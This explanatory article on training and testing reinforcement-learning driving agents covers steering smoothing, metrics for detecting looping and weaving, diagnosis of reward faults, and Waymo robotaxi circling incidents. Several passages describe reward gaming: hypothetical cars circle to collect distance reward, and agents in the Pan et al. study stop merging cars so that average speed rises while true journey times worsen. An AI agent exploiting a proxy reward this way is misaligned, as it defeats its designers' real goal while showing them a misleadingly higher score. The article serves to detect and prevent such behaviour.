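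Too much smoothing can prevent necessary quick reactions. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) describes a method that reduced oscillation by 43.3% on average compared with plain PPO, but the return fell slightly for a one-legged hopping robot. The paper suggests that the method smoothed the policy too much where the robot needed rapid changes. When Ahn and colleagues ran the same method on that robot, its average return was slightly higher than without smoothing, with wide margins of error, so the earlier drop is weak evidence that the method lowers returns. They did find that stronger smoothing lowered returns on the hopping and walking tasks, though penalties on successive actions lowered them less than the alternatives they tried.

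### Filters, steering limits and emergency swerves

Limiting how fast the front wheels can change angle guarantees smoother steering, but the limit also applies in an emergency. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 m/s, must turn its front wheels at up to 23 degrees per second to move 3 metres sideways in one smooth 2-second swerve. With a limit of 10 degrees per second, a swerve of the same shape takes about 2.6 seconds, and the car travels 6 metres farther before completing it.

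That limit would restrict a weave that repeats every 20 metres to a swing of about 0.2 metres. It would still allow a swing of 1.5 metres every 40 metres, with a peak sideways acceleration of 3.7 m/s². A looser limit may have almost no effect. Chisari and colleagues limited their cars' steering rate, but the wheels could still go from full left to full right in 0.2 seconds, and the unsmoothed agent's commands were jittery.

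A low-pass filter smooths steering by blending each command with earlier ones, which adds delay. A filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds delays slow steering movements by about that much. In the earlier example with k = 3, adding this filter to a car that already has a delay of 0.1 seconds could turn smooth corrections into swings. Brunnbauer and colleagues used an adaptive low-pass filter on their real car to protect the steering motor. If the real car will have a steering filter or limit, the simulator should include it during training so the agent can learn to allow for it.

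A modest reward penalty interferes less with emergencies because it discourages steering without preventing it. The swerve above takes about as much steering as one wave of the half-metre weave at the same speed. A weaving car makes 50 such waves on a 1,000-metre route, so its total penalty on squared steering changes is about 50 times that of a single swerve. If the car loses 10 points for weaving over the whole route, it loses about 0.2 for the swerve, far less than any sensible crash penalty.

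For a road car, I would therefore start with a small penalty on squared steering changes, increase it gradually during training, and set any hard limit high enough to allow the fastest swerve the car may need. If the reward penalty slows learning, a penalty on the policy's output is the better-supported alternative. None of these studies measured an emergency swerve with and without smoothing, so I would time one around a suddenly appearing obstacle before accepting either penalty.

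## Testing a trained agent and finding the cause

A designer can detect looping and weaving from an ordinary log of each drive. The log needs the car's position, heading and steering angle at every step, along with each term of the reward. Five measures, taken in this order, cover the behaviours described so far:

1. Net progress divided by distance driven. A direct drive scores close to 1, and a drive that ends where it began scores 0.
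2. The share of steps that revisit an earlier state. The designer divides the map into cells a few metres across and headings into sectors of 30 degrees, then counts the steps on which the car is back in a combination it had left. Speed stays out of the definition, because otherwise a car that came back slightly faster would seem to be somewhere new.
3. Total heading change. Adding up the changes with their signs gives the net turn, and adding them without signs gives the total turning. A full circle adds 360 degrees to both, while a weave adds only to the second.
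4. Steering reversals per kilometre. A reversal is a moment when the front wheels stop turning one way and start turning the other. Ignoring swings of less than about 2 degrees keeps sensor noise out of the count.
5. Reward by component, with a separate sum for each term.

The first measure can compare the shortest legal distance to the destination at the start and end of the drive, calculated on a fixed map. It should not reuse the reward's progress code, because the test would then repeat any error in that code, such as a jump in the measured position.

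### Three drives

Suppose three cars set out on a straight 900-metre route. The first meets a parked van, reverses 20 metres, drives round it and reaches the end. The second turns into a large car park after 20 metres and circles there at 8 m/s until the 300-second limit. The third reaches the end but weaves half a metre to each side every 20 metres.

| Measure | Reverses once | Circles | Weaves |
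|---|---|---|---|
| Net progress / distance driven | 900 m / 940 m = 0.96 | 20 m / 2,400 m = 0.008 | 900 m / 906 m = 0.99 |
| Steps that revisit a state | 18% | 95% | 0% |
| Net turn | 0° | 8,500° | 0° |
| Total turning | about 40° | 8,500° | about 1,600° |
| Steering reversals per km | about 5 | under 1 | about 100 |

The weaving car has the best ratio of the three, and only its total turning and steering reversals show the weaving. The circling car has the steadiest steering. The first car's 18% revisit share comes from a sensible manoeuvre done slowly, so a high share is a reason to review the drive rather than an automatic failure.

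A car that shuttles back and forth in a straight line barely turns, so the heading and steering measures don't detect it, but its ratio is low and its revisit share is high. The ratio is undefined for a parked car and can be close to 1 for a car that waits through green lights, so the test report also needs the arrival rate and trip time.

Suppose the reward is 1 per metre of net progress plus 1 per metre driven, with no arrival bonus. The first car collects 900 + 940 = 1,840 and the circling car 20 + 2,400 = 2,420. The circling car's higher total makes its drive look better, but the component log shows that 99% of that total came from distance driven.

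An average score can hide a drive in which the agent looped. If nine drives out of ten score 0.96 and one scores 0.008, the mean is 0.86, which could be mistaken for slightly untidy driving. The lowest scores are therefore worth listing separately.

Some official measures have a similar weakness. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the average distance driven between times when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that such measures include only the distance travelled and how often one undesirable event occurs. A car could therefore improve its result by circling an empty car park without a disengagement.

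### Conditions to vary

An agent that passes a test on its training routes may have had little chance to loop. Five changes to the test make loops easier to find.

**Longer time limits.** Suppose a car drives 990 metres of a 1,000-metre route at 10 m/s and then circles at 8 m/s just short of the destination. With a limit of 110 seconds, its ratio of route progress to distance driven is 0.92, which looks acceptable. The ratio falls to 0.38 at 300 seconds and 0.20 at 600 seconds. If the agent observes the time remaining, a longer limit gives it input values that were absent from training, so the designer should check that those values aren't causing the drop.

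Closing a road tests whether the car waits, finds another way or starts driving back and forth. A necessary detour also lowers the ratio, so a fair test compares the car's distance with the distance a competent driver would cover on the same blocked map.

To test missed turns, the tester can take over the steering for a few seconds and drive the car past its exit. This tests both the agent's driving and the code that handles replanned routes. Repeating the miss several times shows whether the progress total rises with each trip round the block.

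The test maps should be new to the agent and include roundabouts, car parks, dead ends and a route that crosses itself, especially if the training maps had none of these. A designer who adjusts the reward after watching these tests needs new maps for the next round, because the reward has now been tuned to the old ones.

Testing an agent with both greedy and sampled actions helps to diagnose a loop. A greedy agent always takes its highest-rated action, while sampling keeps the random choices from training. If the car loops only with greedy actions, this suggests that random choices had been knocking it out of the loop during training. A loop that appears only with sampled actions points to exploration noise. The result for the version that will drive the car matters most.

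In a simulator without randomness, a greedy agent repeats the same drive from the same start, so a hundred repeats amount to one test. Starting positions and traffic have to vary between drives. Even then, if 1% of drives contain a loop, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 independent drives and a 5% chance of seeing none in 300.

### Is the reward at fault?

Once a test has found a loop, the designer needs to calculate two returns from a state where the loop begins, one for continuing to loop and one for driving on to the destination. If the agent never finishes, a hand-written controller or a person can drive the route in the simulator to provide the second return. Both calculations must use the same rewards, discount factor, clipping and treatment of time limits as the agent's training.

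If the loop has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the route does, the designer should first suspect the route planner, the observations or the learning.

The circling car shows how much the discount factor matters. When it enters the car park, it has 880 metres to go and 297.5 seconds left. Finishing at 10 m/s earns a reward of 20 per second for 88 seconds, while circling earns 8 per second until time runs out.

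| γ per second | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,760 | 2,380 | The reward |
| 0.999 | 1,685 | 2,060 | The reward |
| 0.99 | 1,174 | 760 | Planner, observations or learning |

At γ = 0.99, a car could still earn more reward by circling just short of the destination, but that doesn't explain why this car stopped heading for it after 20 metres.

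As with shuttling, circling can become the better choice if the car crashes often enough. Here, with γ = 0.99 and no crash penalty, circling is better once the car crashes immediately on more than 35% of its attempts to finish. The designer should therefore repeat the comparison with the agent's own crash rate, or the rate it had when the loop first appeared in training.

When the reward is at fault, the component log shows which term rewards the loop. Recalculating that term by hand from the logged positions then shows whether the error is in the design or the code. If the written formula gives the loop a net reward, the design needs changing. If it gives no net reward but the log shows a gain, the code is wrong, perhaps in how it handles a jump in position.

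When the reward doesn't explain the loop, the easiest thing to check is the route planner, the program that chooses the roads. The designer compares the route the planner gave with the path the car drove. If the planner's route itself loops, the agent was following that route, and the car should stop looping once it has a fixed, sensible one.

The next possible cause to check is what the agent observes. Like the grid-world agents that looped without any shaping reward, a car without memory may repeat the same choice at a junction it has already passed. One way to test this is to retrain the car with the remaining distance or a short history added to its observations.

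Checking the critic's estimates can help identify a learning failure. If the critic estimates the return from continued circling at 1,500 when the calculated return is 760, the agent is acting on a mistaken estimate. Training with several random seeds also helps, but the loop count alone is ambiguous. A loop in two runs out of ten may mean that learning went wrong in those two runs, or that only those two agents found a loop that the reward favours. Comparing the returns can distinguish these cases.

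To confirm either diagnosis, the designer needs to change one thing, retrain the agent and repeat the tests. Knox and colleagues argue that designers should revise the true reward after watching an agent only if the revision makes it a better measure of the result. They would put changes that only help the agent learn in a separate shaping reward, and they recommend reporting the true and shaped returns separately. A designer who follows this advice can see whether a fix improved the driving or only raised the score.

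### Repeating the tests as the agent improves

A stronger learner may find a loop that a weaker one missed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, trained agents on them, and then scored the agents on the true reward, the result each proxy was supposed to stand for.

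More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Network size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

In one traffic case, which resembles a speed reward for driving, the agent controlled the acceleration of some cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed across all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the far more numerous cars on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

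Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game, where the agent flew a plane and the proxy reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. Yet Pan and colleagues list this proxy among the four that did not cause misalignment in their main comparison, which mostly varied network size. A larger network and a longer training run are therefore each a reason to repeat the tests.

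Checking that reward and arrivals rise together is a weak test of whether optimising the reward will do harm. In most of the 2022 cases, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across an agent's episodes, including cases where optimising the proxy did harm.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but each of the three detectors they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. Bad agents are easier to detect when the task is driving to a destination, because a tester can measure arrival and net progress directly.

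The study is several years old, and none of its traffic agents could steer in a circle. It shows that a reward can appear sound until the learner improves, but it does not measure how often this happens with driving agents. Jaeger and colleagues later found similar evidence in driving, where their agents did far worse on the Roach reward when trained with larger batches.

The designer can run the same set of test drives on saved versions of the agent throughout training, and again whenever the network, training length or learning algorithm changes. The warning sign is a return that rises while the progress ratio or arrival rate falls. A single test at the end could show that the progress ratio or arrival rate is low, but not that it fell as the return rose.

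### Robotaxis that drove in circles

Circling on a public road is not by itself evidence of a faulty training reward. Several Waymo robotaxis have done it, and the company has mostly attributed it to routing.

On 9 December 2024 a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, circled a car park with a passenger who was trying to catch a flight. A support agent told him the car might have a "routing issue", according to FOX Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*. Waymo said the delay was just over five minutes and that a later software update addressed the problem. It did not say whether the update fixed routing only at that location or more generally, according to Kowatek's *I’m getting dizzy*, a repost of an Ars Technica report.

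The same month, a video showed an empty Waymo car repeatedly circling a roundabout. The Driven's *Waymo robotaxi gets stuck endlessly circling roundabout* (2024) mentions reports of 37 laps but does not confirm the figure. Waymo again said it had dealt with the issue through a software update.

In 2026, residents of an Atlanta neighbourhood filmed one empty Waymo car after another entering a dead-end street, turning round and leaving. One neighbour counted 50 cars in an hour, according to Fox News' *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*. Waymo told local television that its cars wait in busy areas to be near likely customers, and that it had worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior". FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* notes that Waymo did not explain why the cars had gone to that street.

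Outsiders can't check these brief company statements, and the statements don't rule out a contribution from training. They still make the route planner the first place to look. A video can show a poor ratio of progress to distance, but not the route the planner issued or any reward used to train the car's software.

A locked gate is a simpler explanation for another case of circling. Ettinger's *Waymo driverless car gets trapped in parking lot until human overrides it* describes a Waymo car that drove into a post office car park in Venice, California, where the exit was shut, and circled five times until a human driver took over. This was still a failure, because the car could have tried to leave the way it came in. But software with no learned reward could do the same if its rules made it keep heading for a closed exit.

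Long trips can also look like loops when they aren't. A passenger in Austin, Texas, said that a 10-minute trip in a Tesla Cybercab took 70 minutes. *Cybercab 10 dakikalık sürüşü 70 dakikalık şehir turuna dönüştürdü*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, attributes this to rules that kept the car off motorways and railway crossings. Such a trip would have a very low ratio if measured against the shortest route on an ordinary map, but could score close to 1 if measured against the shortest route the car was allowed to take.
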